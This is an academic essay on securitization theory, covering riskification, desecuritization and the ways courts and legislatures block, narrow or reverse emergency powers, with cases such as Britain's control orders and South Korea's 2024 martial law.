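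Bourbeau finds both positions incomplete. Scholars who look only for dramatic speeches miss gradual change, as McDonald had also objected. Those who look only at routine have trouble explaining sudden change and offer little guidance on which practices concern security and which are just paperwork. If every form a border official stamps produces insecurity, the idea explains very little. Bigo's version also concentrates on professionals, whereas Roxanne Doty has studied civilians who organize patrols along the US-Mexico border.

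Bourbeau suggests that speeches may start a securitization which routine then locks in, but also that officials may act first and politicians speak later, to justify what already exists. When the speech comes first, a legislature can intervene before anyone has hired staff or signed contracts. Otherwise it hears about the practice only when officials want cover for what they already do. Refusing then means closing down a working system, and its defenders can point to whatever it has caught.

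### Threats to defeat and risks to govern

Much of this routine work concerns harm that may never happen. Scholars of risk had suggested that risk was effectively the new security, because it made exceptional measures permanent and aimed them at dangers that were merely possible. Olaf Corry's 2012 paper *Securitisation and ‘riskification’* argued that the Copenhagen School's theory had not been updated to reflect this change, and proposed *riskification* as a speech act separate from securitization. Scholars have since used the distinction to classify American government documents on artificial intelligence.

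In Corry's scheme, as Floyd quotes it, securitization sets a community against dangerous outsiders whom it cannot govern, while riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible. For example, an enemy fleet is a threat, while houses on a flood plain are a risk that a government can reduce by moving the houses, raising the riverbanks or teaching people what to do in a flood. The table compares both with ordinary politics.

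| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will destroy the referent object unless people act before a point of no return | Present conditions could lead to harm at some uncertain time | A problem has costs and competes with other problems for money and attention |
| Political aim | Defeat the danger or keep it out | Make the referent object less vulnerable and better able to govern itself | Reach a decision that enough people can live with |
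| Typical measures | Secrecy, detention without charge, military force | Monitoring, precautionary rules, permanent programmes | Taxes, subsidies, public services, regulations that a later majority can repeal |

Scholars disagree about how separate the columns are. Thomas Diez and his colleagues, whose work Mees and Surian build on, place threat and risk on a single continuum of securitization. They describe risk politics as a milder emergency that may never end. If they are right, a government that stops calling terrorism a war and starts managing it as a risk has only made the emergency milder. In Corry's scheme, it has begun doing something different, although the issue is still some way from ordinary politics.

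Floyd rejects the division. She objects that the scholar decides whether officials are "doing" risk or security without asking what the officials think they are doing. The objection has some force against Mees and Surian, who studied 19 Dutch policy documents and interviewed seven policymakers and experts. Their framework lists "probability", "resilience" and "precaution" as signs of risk, and "urgent", "survival" and "security" as signs of threat, so a civil servant who writes "security" out of habit would make a document look more concerned with threat. But officials also have reasons to use whatever terms attract funding, so their own account can't settle the question either. What officials are allowed to do and who can stop them are better evidence than words alone.

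By that standard, Dutch flood protection falls mainly under risk. Mees and Surian found signs of riskification in water policy, though not in policy on heat stress or drought, and the Delta Programme consists of long-term planning and building. Buzan and his co-authors had good reason to call dykes a security matter, since dykes get priority because the Dutch see flooding as a threat to their survival. But the measures are based on a published law that a parliamentary majority could change, and the old emergency now mostly affects the budget.

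Dutch climate policy as a whole is harder to classify because the language and the measures don't match. The 2019 national security strategy lists climate change among the main threats to the country, and the cabinet calls it the challenge of the present generation. In 2022 the government created the post of Minister for Climate and Energy, with a fund and a mandate to oversee other ministries' climate policies. This is a modest new power, and a generous reading of Salter's fourth question would count it as evidence of securitization. But governments create ministers and funds all the time, and this minister's work can be challenged in parliament. So far the language of threat has led to ordinary politics, as Diez and his colleagues found for climate policy in general.

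American airport screening began as a response to a threat and has become routine. Passengers complain about the queues, Congress votes on the screening agency's budget and newspapers mock its rules, all of which is ordinary politics. Yet officers still search millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, on the premise that one missed bomb would be a catastrophe. Screening is best described as an institutionalized securitization surrounded by ordinary political argument. People can change the details of the search much more easily than they can question whether to search at all.

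These cases complicate the hope that institutions will restrain emergency politics. An agency created in response to an emergency can keep it going for decades after the politicians who declared it have retired, and the features that help an institution resist a government also help it do this. A fund that ministers can't raid protects the dykes from a careless cabinet, but the same kind of fund could protect a surveillance programme from a parliament that wanted to end it. Expert staff with the authority to tell a minister that his threat is exaggerated can use that same authority to tell parliament that the danger remains.

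Whether an institution can reverse securitization depends a lot on whether it needs the threat to justify its staff and budget. When a terrorist campaign ends, a court still has other cases to hear and a legislature has other laws to pass. A border police force or a counter-terrorism centre may lose staff and money, which gives its leaders a reason to look for another threat. Bigo may underrate how sincerely they believe in these threats, but his point about their interests doesn't require bad faith.

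Risk programmes are the hardest to reverse. A war can end and an emergency law can expire, but some risk of flooding or attack will always remain. A parliament that wants to shrink such a programme has no declaration to revoke, so it has to decide how much risk to tolerate, usually on the advice of the officials who run the programme, and take the blame if something happens afterwards.

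## What desecuritization is and when it is desirable

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined desecuritization in 1998 as moving issues "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process" of politics. Closing a surveillance programme, repealing an emergency law and making peace with an old enemy can all count. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen compares how scholars have used the idea and stresses that, on this definition, an issue has to move from securitized to politicized, so that people argue about it openly and governments make decisions about it. An issue that drops out of public debate has left emergency treatment without becoming politicized.

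A failed securitizing move can look like desecuritization. If a minister warns that a regional party will destroy the country and parliament ignores him, nobody has treated the party as an emergency, so there is nothing to desecuritize. The two are harder to tell apart when a regime depends on making the same move repeatedly. Wæver describes the events of 1989 in Eastern Europe as "sudden desecuritization through a speech-act failure", since the failure also ended a long-standing emergency. Something similar can happen on a small scale when an emergency power must be renewed every year, because a legislature that votes against renewal both refuses a new claim and ends an old securitization.

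Desecuritization is a change in how people treat a danger, whether or not the danger has gone. An emergency decree may keep a border closed after an epidemic has ended. Conversely, most governments lifted their Covid-19 restrictions while the virus was still killing people.

Silence is harder to interpret, because a danger can go unmentioned when everybody takes it for granted, as with the Dutch dykes. Officials may also use mild words for harsh policies. Hansen gives the example of politicians who say that immigrants would be "better helped in their own environments" while border controls stay as strict as before. A researcher who counted alarming speeches would record a desecuritization here that a count of detentions would not show.

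### Wæver's three options

In a chapter on the European Union published in 2000, Wæver listed three options for reducing the number of issues on the security agenda. The simplest is not to speak of an issue as security, as he had recommended for pollution. Strictly speaking, this prevents securitization rather than undoing it.

Even when an issue is already a security matter, people can choose responses that don't keep increasing fear on both sides. When one country arms because it fears its neighbour, the neighbour has a new reason to arm, and each mistakes the other's fear for hostility. Wæver's model for avoiding this was détente, the easing of tension between the two Cold War blocs. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt explained his country's policy as "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". The idea was that if the eastern governments felt less threatened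 by the West, they would have fewer excuses for repression.

People can also move an issue back into ordinary politics, an aim Wæver summed up as "less security, more politics!" The Helsinki Accords of 1975, an agreement between the Cold War blocs, had a section on contacts between their citizens. Wæver interprets the years of argument over human rights and these contacts as a negotiation over how far eastern governments could use extraordinary means against dealings with the West. With each concession, a government would begin to handle as ordinary trade or culture something it had treated as subversion.

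Wæver concedes that this strategy did not itself bring about the changes of 1989, but he thinks it softened the eastern societies enough to make those changes possible. This is plausible but hard to check, because we cannot know how the 1980s would have gone without détente. Before the collapse, he also held that the East-West conflict could only be managed, and that Western governments should not directly support opposition movements in the East. Dissidents in prison in 1985 might fairly have objected that this policy reassured the governments that had jailed them and denied them direct support.

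### Four forms of desecuritization

Hansen found four forms of desecuritization in the literature, and a real case may combine several of them.

She calls the kind of desecuritization that Wæver saw in détente *change through stabilization*. The parties recognize each other as legitimate and stop talking about security, but the conflict stays in the background. One of her examples is the Hungarian minorities in the countries around Hungary. The European Union pressed prospective members to settle such problems without force or talk of threats, and the issue receded. In early 2011, however, there was tension between Hungary and Slovakia because Hungary had granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad. The calm may have depended on each side continuing to accommodate the other.

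In *replacement*, one issue leaves the security agenda while another enters it. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat found that Turkey stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats while it was starting to treat northern Iraq as one. Andreas Behnke thinks replacement is inevitable, because he follows Schmitt in believing that a political community needs an enemy. If he is right, institutions can redirect securitization but never reduce it. The Turkish case only shows that replacement sometimes happens. Some replacements are much less dangerous than others. Wæver has suggested that the European Union defines itself against Europe's own violent past, which doesn't require treating any living people as enemies.

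*Rearticulation* means offering a political solution to the grievance behind the security claim. Danes and Germans fought over their borderland in 1848–50 and again in 1864. A referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side turned the border into a matter of ordinary politics, and today it is hardly a political issue. Neither minority sought a new threat to its identity, which counts against Behnke's argument. But Germany had just lost a world war, so its consent was not entirely free, and a later politician can reopen any settlement. Even so, this is probably the most useful of Hansen's examples for studying institutions, because voters and legislators did much to bring about the change.

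In *silencing*, people disappear from the discussion. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, international agencies and their local partners ran programmes to return fighters to civilian life. Megan MacKenzie found that these organisations described the women who had fought as abductees, camp followers, domestic workers and sex slaves. They saw the male fighters as a danger to the peace, so they gave the men money and attention that the women did not receive. Hansen has doubts about calling this desecuritization because the women never entered ordinary politics, though as combatants they had belonged to a group treated as a security matter.

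Taking an issue out of debate is not always unjust. Hansen imagines a society that treats people with HIV as a danger until researchers find an affordable cure. Handing the disease to health officials as a technical matter might then protect the budget and keep the panic from returning. But she also describes Yugoslavia, where public debate after the Second World War excluded the atrocities that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed. That silence may have made it easier for politicians to use those atrocities to rally people in the late 1980s.

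### Announcing that a threat is over

Hansen, following Wæver, points out that nobody can desecuritize an issue by saying "I hereby declare this issue to no longer be a threat". The announcement still treats the issue as a question of threat and leaves the speaker to decide the answer. If a president told the country that its Muslim citizens no longer endangered it, those citizens would have good reason to feel less safe. Wæver made the general point in 1995 that people who feel secure still have a security problem and some response to it, whereas people without the problem don't think about security at all.

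On Hansen's account, people have to start dealing with each other differently to desecuritize an issue. They can't first agree that a danger has passed and then agree to stop mentioning it. Claudia Aradau, a critic of the Copenhagen School, proposed discussing women in the sex trade as workers rather than as victims or migrants. This would raise questions about pay and conditions, which are not obviously matters for the police.

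Jonathan Luke Austin (not the philosopher of speech acts) and Philippe Beaulieu-Brossard argued in 2018 that one act can securitize and desecuritize at once. Suppose a prime minister says after a bombing that the enemy is a handful of extremists and not Islam. He no longer treats most Muslims as part of the threat, but he ties the rest to it more firmly. Because it now matters which group a particular person belongs to, the police will try to find out. The programmes in Sierra Leone had a similar double effect when they singled out the men as a danger.

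Legislatures can avoid part of this difficulty, because a law that repeals detention without charge removes the power whatever its preamble says about the threat. But the reasons members give can affect whether the power is later restored. If they say they are repealing it because the army has beaten the terrorists, they imply that a new threat would justify bringing it back. If they say instead that no government should have such a power, the next minister who wants it must argue against that principle as well as show that there is a danger.

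### Can minority rights leave security behind?

Paul Roe and Matti Jutila disagreed about whether some issues can ever be free of security. Jef Huysmans had suggested that people could undo the image of the threatening migrant by showing the many other things each migrant is, such as a nurse or a father, until the label explains very little. Roe, in *Securitization and minority rights* (2004), thought this might work for individual migrants but not for a national minority, whose members want to keep the label. When they ask for schools in their own language, they are asking to survive as a group. Roe concluded that such claims always involve some concern for "societal security", meaning the security of a group's identity, and that desecuritizing them may be "logically impossible" in certain cases. According to EuropeNow's *Securitization and Minority Rights*, he thought a state could still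 manage the issue with liberal democratic policies that make both minority and majority feel secure.

Jutila replied in 2006 with an article subtitled "Against Determinism". Jutila argues that the trouble comes from stories that tie a political community to one exclusive identity, so that any gain for the minority looks like a loss for the nation. In this view, people can change those stories, and a minority can then keep making claims as a group without alarming anyone. Roe put the choice between the two positions in the title of his 2006 rejoinder, *Reconstructing identities or managing minorities*.

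The Danish-German border supports Jutila's argument, since the minorities on both sides still exist as groups and neither relies on a story of threat. It shows that minorities can in principle do without securitization. But Roe was writing mainly about Central and Eastern Europe, and one calm border elsewhere doesn't refute his argument about that region.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as security. Roe includes a group's concern for its own survival. If securitization also requires a claim to exceptional measures, as it does in the 1998 definition, then a minority with a language statute, a language budget and a few seats on the school board is already in ordinary politics, even if its leaders are anxious. On that definition, desecuritization could achieve little more than what Roe calls managing the issue.

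The same problem arises for the High Commissioner on National Minorities of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), who tries to prevent ethnic conflict. Kemp (2022), in *Politics and National Minorities*, reports the philosopher Will Kymlicka's objection that labelling minority issues "security-related" is itself harmful. Kymlicka believes the High Commissioner makes tensions worse and sacrifices justice to security. He also accuses the OSCE of a double standard, taking a justice-based approach to Western Europe and a security-based one to the East.

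Gwendolyn Sasse takes a middle position in *Securitization or securing rights* (2005). She accepts that minority issues have a security side and argues that rights-based policies are the best way to deal with it. This seems right, but a government that grants rights to maintain stability may withdraw them if it decides that another policy would work better.

### Is desecuritization always better?

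The Copenhagen School prefers desecuritization because securitization cuts debate short, permits secrecy and gives more power to whoever claims to see the threat. But Wæver wrote that sometimes "responsibility will entail securitisation in order to block the worst". He declined to give universal principles for recognizing such cases because he thought every political situation is unique and somebody has to choose and take responsibility for the choice.

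In Hansen's account, Aradau objects that the theory pays too little attention to politics and that desecuritization has no political force. For example, returning a trafficked woman to ordinary politics may leave her with no papers and no vote. Aradau therefore prefers emancipation, in which people whom the existing order excludes claim equal standing in it. A defender of the Copenhagen School could answer that ordinary politics at least leaves room for such a claim, while emergency politics does not. That is true, but it helps only people who can get a hearing.

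Rita Floyd wanted the kind of principles that Wæver declined to give. In a 2019 book, which Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022), in *The morality of security*, summarize and debate, she adapted them from the old theory of just war. She considers securitization permissible if it meets five conditions:

- A real threat to survival exists, with a sufficiently high probability, and not just a belief in one.
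- The referent object deserves defending because it helps to meet basic human needs. Among states, Floyd thinks only democracies qualify.
- The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect it.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- Securitization has a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics.

The measures must address only that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. If the five conditions are met, a government is permitted to securitize, but it has a duty to do so only if ordinary politics has already failed. Floyd's standards are so strict that, she admits, there may be no real securitization that meets them.

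She is stricter about when and how securitization must end. Those responsible must end an unjust securitization immediately, and a just one once it has neutralized the threat and any new threats related to it. Ideally they should announce the end publicly, stop the security language and measures at once, and repair the damage so that the emergency doesn't return. Wæver and Hansen think such an announcement can't desecuritize an issue, but people living under a curfew need to know that they may go out, so a clear official ending is worthwhile even if announcing it means using the language of security.

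Floyd's critics in the symposium doubt that her conditions can do all this. Jessica Wolfendale points out that the slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had no reasonable chance of success and so would fail the test, although people now regard them as heroic. Ian Loader, a criminologist, expects officials to deny that they are securitizing anything and to say they have no time to weigh the evidence as carefully as Floyd asks. Loader's objection is serious if officials have to judge themselves, but weaker if a legislature or a court applies the conditions instead.

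Loader would rather strengthen ordinary politics so that it can handle fear without emergency measures. He cites a study of Copenhagen, where local authorities thought concrete blocks against terrorist attacks threatened to securitize public life, and drew on the city's tradition of openness to tame and transform the blocks. He also warns that desecuritization seldom restores what existed before, because governments find new uses for powers they acquired to fight terrorism.

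Fiona de Londras, a law professor, raises the hardest case for Floyd's rule about endings. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every member state to change its criminal law to suppress terrorist financing. The resolution set no end date, and nobody intended one. New committees, databases and obligations followed, and de Londras sees no way to undo them. Floyd's theory covers only exceptional measures, so it may not apply to permanent ones like these. Even if it does, nobody can finally declare the threat of terrorism neutralized.

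Other scholars question whether securitization is always bad for democracy. Diez (2023), in *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation*, calls it progressive when it draws attention to harm that would otherwise go unaddressed, looks beyond one nation or state, and doesn't shut out people who disagree. He calls it regressive when it protects "our" territory against outsiders, or when it stigmatizes people and takes away their freedoms. In his view, governments could have treated Covid-19 as a danger to everyone, but mostly treated it as a danger to their own nations.

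In *Transformative securitization*, Holm and Dreyer distinguish claims that aim to preserve the existing order from claims that use a crisis to remake it. They look at how Denmark and Norway responded to Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change. Some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate. Climate politics is their best example of the transformative kind, because citizens drove it and demanded lasting change on behalf of later generations.

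Climate change is an odd case to rest the argument on, though, because, as in the Netherlands, talk of a climate emergency has produced few exceptional powers. The case is good evidence that citizens can sound an alarm without damaging democracy, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government accepted the alarm and asked for the powers.

### Blocking, narrowing and reversing

An institution can respond to a securitizing move without settling these ethical arguments. It can *block* the move by refusing it, so that the exceptional measures never take effect. A parliament that votes down a bill for detention without charge has blocked the move, even if most members think the separatists are dangerous but consider the criminal law sufficient. An institution can *narrow* a move by accepting the emergency but limiting what the government may do about it. The legislature might grant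 the detention power for only six months, or require a judge to review each case. An institution can *reverse* a securitization by ending exceptional measures that are already in force, whether by repealing them, refusing to renew them or ruling them unlawful. Only reversal is desecuritization in the strict sense, and only if the issue then reaches ordinary politics.

An observer can tell these outcomes apart by comparing what the government asked for, what it received and what it could still do a few years later. The last comparison is necessary because some of the research for Total Information Awareness, for example, survived after Congress seemed to have blocked the program, which made the result closer to narrowing. Governments usually ask for several powers at once, and an institution may block one, narrow another and leave a third alone.

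A government that expects one audience to refuse a measure may also look for another. De Londras describes states that get counter-terrorism measures adopted internationally and then introduce them at home as obligations. A national parliament can still object, but by then the debate is about whether to break international law.

Reversing securitization is usually harder than blocking it, partly because, as Hansen notes, a government with emergency powers can keep facts from the public, including facts that would have led people to withdraw their acceptance. She suggests that critics can bring a practice to public attention even after it has become routine. The politicians who are formally responsible must then defend it in their own names or cut it back.

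## How courts and legislatures block, narrow or redirect emergency powers

A minister who has to defend an emergency power in his own name may win the argument and keep the power. An institution usually has to be *entrenched* to take it away, meaning that the government of the day can't quickly remove the institution's powers, staff or independence.

### What makes an institution hard to push aside

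Writing limits on emergency powers into a constitution gives them some protection. *State of Emergency*, a book-length economic analysis of emergency rules, leaves out ordinary statutes because governments can change them too easily in a crisis to be bound by them. But some constitutions are easy to change too. Viktor Orbán's government repeatedly rewrote the emergency provisions of Hungary's constitution after 2010, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, which compares five democracies that declined. Orbán could do this because his coalition held the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. An ordinary statute can also bind a government that lacks the votes to repeal it or doesn't want the embarrassment of trying.

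Judges also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for ruling against the government. After the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish government used a state of emergency to purge judges along with civil servants and academics, so judges lost their protection when people most needed the courts.

A legislature's ability to end emergency powers depends heavily on what happens if nobody votes. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to fund a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted to end it, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The emergency continued because American law required Congress to override the veto, and Congress did not have the votes. An expiry clause instead requires the government to win a vote to keep the power, so undecided legislators can end it by doing nothing.

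A legislature must also be able to meet in time to challenge emergency powers. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, and enough of them got into the building that night to hold the vote. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes this to large crowds, the Assembly's staff and some hesitation among the security forces. Unlike Hindenburg in 1930, a South Korean president can't respond to such a vote by dissolving the legislature.

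### Sixteen detainees and forty-five control orders

Few countries have had a confrontation as clear as South Korea's. Bright describes a slower one in Britain, where courts, Parliament and ministers argued for ten years over what the government could do to people it suspected of terrorism but did not prosecute.

After the September 2001 attacks, the British security services believed that certain foreigners living in the country posed an imminent threat. They had little hard evidence, courts would not admit some kinds of surveillance material, and the services did not want to reveal their methods at a trial. The government also could not deport the men to countries where they might face torture, because the European Court of Human Rights had forbidden this in the *Chahal* case of 1996.

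The government could therefore have tried to break the ban on deportation, change how criminal courts handled secret evidence, or override the men's rights to liberty and a fair hearing. It chose to override their rights. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the Home Secretary could detain a foreign national indefinitely without charge if he reasonably believed the person's presence was a risk to national security and suspected them of terrorism. Britain formally suspended part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights to allow this. A special immigration tribunal reviewed the detentions, but its procedure denied detainees most of the rights an accused person normally has. The government detained 16 men between 2001 and 2005.

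In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the detentions. All but one of them accepted that there was a public emergency, or at least left that judgment to the government. But they found indefinite detention out of proportion to the threat the men posed, and discriminatory because the power applied only to foreigners.

The ruling did not free the men, because under the Human Rights Act the judges could declare the law incompatible with the Convention but could not strike it down. However, Parliament had required a yearly vote to keep the detention power in force, and the next deadline was in March 2005. Ministers therefore had three months to respond before they would have had to ask Parliament to renew a power that the country's highest court had just condemned. The ruling or the deadline alone would probably have achieved much less.

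In January 2005 the government proposed *control orders* instead. Parliament approved them that March, allowing the Home Secretary to impose a curfew on a suspect, make him report to the police daily, vet his visitors, forbid group meetings and restrict his internet use. Police surveillance and electronic tags were supposed to enforce the rules. A committee of senior politicians had already recommended restrictions short of detention in 2003, but the Home Office had dismissed electronic tagging as too weak in 2004. Bright thinks ministers took up the idea in some desperation, because they had told the country that it faced a mortal danger and had no other solution to offer.

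Parliament, the empowering audience for the new measure, bargained over its terms. Members complained bitterly about how little time they had, and the opposition's Dominic Grieve called the haste "grotesque". The House of Lords held one of its longest sittings. The government won very narrowly, after conceding that a judge would review each order.

The courts then restricted control orders in stages. In 2007 the Law Lords ruled that an 18-hour curfew, combined with the other restrictions, amounted to detention, and the government cut its longest curfews to 16 hours. *Anti-terrorism control orders* (2009) found that the litigation had forced important changes but left the system "essentially intact". In June 2009 the Law Lords held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to instruct the *special advocate*, a lawyer who represented him in secret hearings. Ministers revoked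 two orders rather than disclose the information. But *The Role of the Courts in Imposing Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (Macdonald, 2013) quotes a parliamentary committee that called their general response "passive and minimalist".

While judges narrowed the orders, officials found new uses for them. In September 2007 the Home Office refused to let one man, who hoped to go to medical school, take a college biology course because it might teach him to handle materials useful for an attack. It later let him take an English class. Nothing in the 2005 debates suggests that Parliament expected the Home Secretary to decide what people could study. Another man, Cerie Bullivant, said he could work only for an employer who would accept calls from the Home Office asking whether they knew he was a terrorist. A court later quashed the order against him.

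The orders did not provide much security either. Of the 45 people placed under them, seven escaped. Some never wore a tag, and the system's independent reviewer said the government lacked the resources to watch everyone around the clock.

A new coalition government replaced control orders in December 2011 with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures. The new law ended forced relocation, limited the measures to two years unless fresh evidence appeared, and required the Home Secretary to have a reasonable belief, not just suspicion, that the person was involved in terrorism. The independent reviewer considered this a new model, while others called it "rebranding". The Home Secretary still made the decision, normally after getting the High Court's permission. Parliament brought back forced relocation in 2015 and raised the time limit to five years in 2021.

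The government had therefore lost the power to lock up foreign suspects indefinitely, a real reversal. But it could still restrict people without a trial, partly on secret evidence, and it could now restrict British citizens too, whom the 2001 detention power had not covered.

### Pressure on the weakest rule

Bright uses the British case to explain which rule gives way once a threat is accepted. Governments, courts and legislatures weigh the rules against one another as well as against the danger, and the pressure shifts to the rule they defend least, which he calls the *breaking point*. In Britain, the right to choose a college course proved weaker than the right not to be locked up.

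Technology made it easier to bargain over liberty. Prison takes away nearly all of a person's freedom at once, but with an electronic tag and a set of conditions, officials can separately take away free evenings, the telephone or the choice of friends. Bright calls this *disaggregation*. It gives judges more separate freedoms to protect, but it also lets a government keep proposing slightly milder restrictions until somebody agrees.

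The argument risks being circular, since the weakest rule might simply be whichever one broke. It is more persuasive about what happens next. After the judges defended physical liberty in 2004, the government turned to long curfews, and after they limited curfews in 2007, it kept the shorter ones and continued to use secret evidence. But a different government might have chosen differently. The new government in 2010, for example, gave up forced relocation although no court had ruled it out altogether.

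A legal victory may also shift the burden to other people. After the finding of discrimination, ministers couldn't single out foreigners, and one way to comply was a law that also covered citizens. The new restrictions were lighter but applied to a larger group. This may have been a good outcome in a democracy, because voters watch a power more closely when it could apply to them, but the 16 detainees and the citizens who later faced curfews might have disagreed.

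Bright warns that his conclusion may not apply everywhere, because it depends on strong institutions that examine each breach of a rule, which authoritarian governments rarely face. Even strong democracies have places that their courts don't reach. Douglas (2014), in *Law, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Terrorism*, compared counterterrorism law in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand up to mid-2012 and concluded that the worst abuses took place outside the law.

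Torture is Douglas's clearest example. None of the five legislatures loosened its ban on torture to fight terrorism. American officials nonetheless abused prisoners abroad, relying on secret Justice Department memoranda that the department later withdrew. In the cases he followed, no victim of brutal treatment by American officials outside the United States had won damages. Maher Arar, a Canadian whom American authorities sent to Syria, where he was tortured, lost his appeal seven to five, partly because the case involved foreign relations and state secrets. The ban on torture was strong in any criminal trial in New York but weak in a prison in Afghanistan, and a government that cannot change a rule may look for places where nobody enforces it.

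This doesn't prove that legal limits cause illegal abuse, because officials who believe torture works might use it under permissive laws too. Douglas himself thinks war explains much of the problem, since most of the victims were captured in armed conflict.

### When judges defer

The British judges let the government decide whether an emergency existed, then examined the measures it took in response. This only partly fits the view of the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who argued in 2007 that the executive has the best information and that judges who balance security against liberty in an emergency are "amateurs playing at security policy". Macdonald replies that politicians often interpret expert evidence politically and misjudge the risk. The small group of judges who heard the control order cases had also developed their own expertise, which Britain's Supreme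 Court recognized.

Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the 2004 case, disliked the word "deference". He preferred to ask which institution was more competent to decide a question, and he thought judges had a larger role the more legal the question was. On this view, ministers should mostly judge how severe the terrorist threat is, while judges can decide whether it is lawful to detain a foreign national but not a British citizen who poses the same danger. American courts have had to consider the same question of who should decide in the litigation over the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic.

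Douglas's comparison suggests that judges are most likely to act against long detention without conviction and the use of evidence that the affected person cannot see, because they intervened most in those areas. In 2007, for example, a unanimous Canadian Supreme Court overruled a unanimous lower court on the secret evidence used to detain foreigners. Detention and secret evidence concern who may be imprisoned and what counts as a fair hearing, which judges understand better than ministers do.

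Courts did much less to limit other counterterrorism powers. The Patriot Act, the main American counterterrorism law of 2001, survived almost intact, as did most bans on organizations and nearly all the new terrorism offences. The only surveillance power struck down was Britain's power to stop and search people, which every British court that heard the challenge had upheld before the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. American judges also dismissed many cases without deciding whether the government had broken the law, because the person suing could not show that he was affected or because the case might expose state secrets.

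Courts can review emergency powers without judging the danger by examining the source of those powers. *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how the highest courts of Michigan and Wisconsin invalidated emergency orders based on how much power a legislature may hand over to the executive. Such rulings require no knowledge of viruses, but they can strike down a sensible health measure as easily as a foolish one.

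### Legislatures and expiry dates

Douglas found less support than he might have expected for civil libertarians' common claim that haste produces bad counterterrorism laws. Governments do press legislatures to act quickly after an attack, but Britain passed its broad Terrorism Act 2000 with no recent attack to prompt it. Other countries copied much of that law after September 2001. Canada did so within a few months but gave its government narrower powers than the British law did. More time may help a legislature, but it won't help much if most members already agree with the government.

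Legislatures weakened nearly every bill that Douglas studied, and almost never gave a government more power than it had requested. Opposition parties rarely proposed tougher measures than ministers did. In 2002, Australia's Parliament did not pass a bill that would have let the security service compel people to answer questions. It passed the bill in 2003 with much stronger safeguards. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, conservative Republicans who distrusted the FBI joined civil libertarian Democrats in Congress to defeat most of the proposed new powers against domestic terrorism.

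But Douglas also found that legislatures after 2001 often gave governments all or almost all of what they wanted. A government that expects amendments can ask for more than it needs, so a weakened bill may be what ministers originally wanted.

Most powers with an expiry clause survived the vote on renewal, but some did not. Canada's Parliament let the powers in its 2001 law to compel testimony and to impose conditions on suspects lapse, though a Conservative government restored them, with a new expiry clause, after it won a majority. The US Congress changed a controversial Patriot Act provision on access to library and other records when it came up for renewal. Britain's coalition government let the maximum period for questioning terrorism suspects fall back to its 2003 level.

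Even this modest record may overstate the effect of sunset clauses. Legislators attach expiry dates to the powers they like least, as Douglas observes, and some of those powers might have been repealed anyway. But the British case shows that counting failed renewals misses part of the clauses' effect, because an approaching deadline can make a government change its policy before anyone votes.

Legislatures sometimes take back emergency powers abruptly. All fifty American governors used sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, and many state legislatures then stripped governors of powers that had accumulated over generations. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, considers this a shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection. He has a point, since a governor who needs the legislature's consent for everything may act too late in an epidemic. But legislators had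 just seen how long an emergency could last, and it was reasonable for them to want a say in the next one.

### Do emergencies damage democracies?

These examples mostly come from countries where courts and elections kept working. Researchers have compared declared emergencies across many countries to see what happens more widely.

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years but put the figure at 59 percent. The change suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison.

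Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases of substantial democratic decline, then matched those cases to records of declared emergencies. It also took account of other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When such a decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

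A 75 percent increase can still leave the risk small. If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent. More importantly, the emergency may not be the cause. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare one, and a violent crisis could produce both an emergency and a decline. Statistical controls for wealth and inequality can't remove this problem of *reverse causation*, because they don't measure what a leader intends. The two researchers recognized the problem in 2019, comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make it worse.

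The Israel Democracy Institute's comparison helps explain how an emergency could weaken a democracy. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's government jailed tens of thousands of people, closed newspapers and then held a vote on a new presidential constitution while political activity was still restricted. In Venezuela, the legislature gave Hugo Chávez the power to make laws in 2000, and he issued 49 decrees. But the institute chose its five countries because their democracies had declined, so the comparison can't show how often emergencies end harmlessly. The institute accepts that many democracies have come through them intact.

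Emergencies may be easier to link to repression than to the decline of a whole political system. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that declaring an emergency after terrorist attacks generally led to substantially more government repression. Governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, which suggests they expected voters to dislike it. Countries already under an emergency suffered more attacks, though this may only mean that governments declare emergencies where the danger is greatest.

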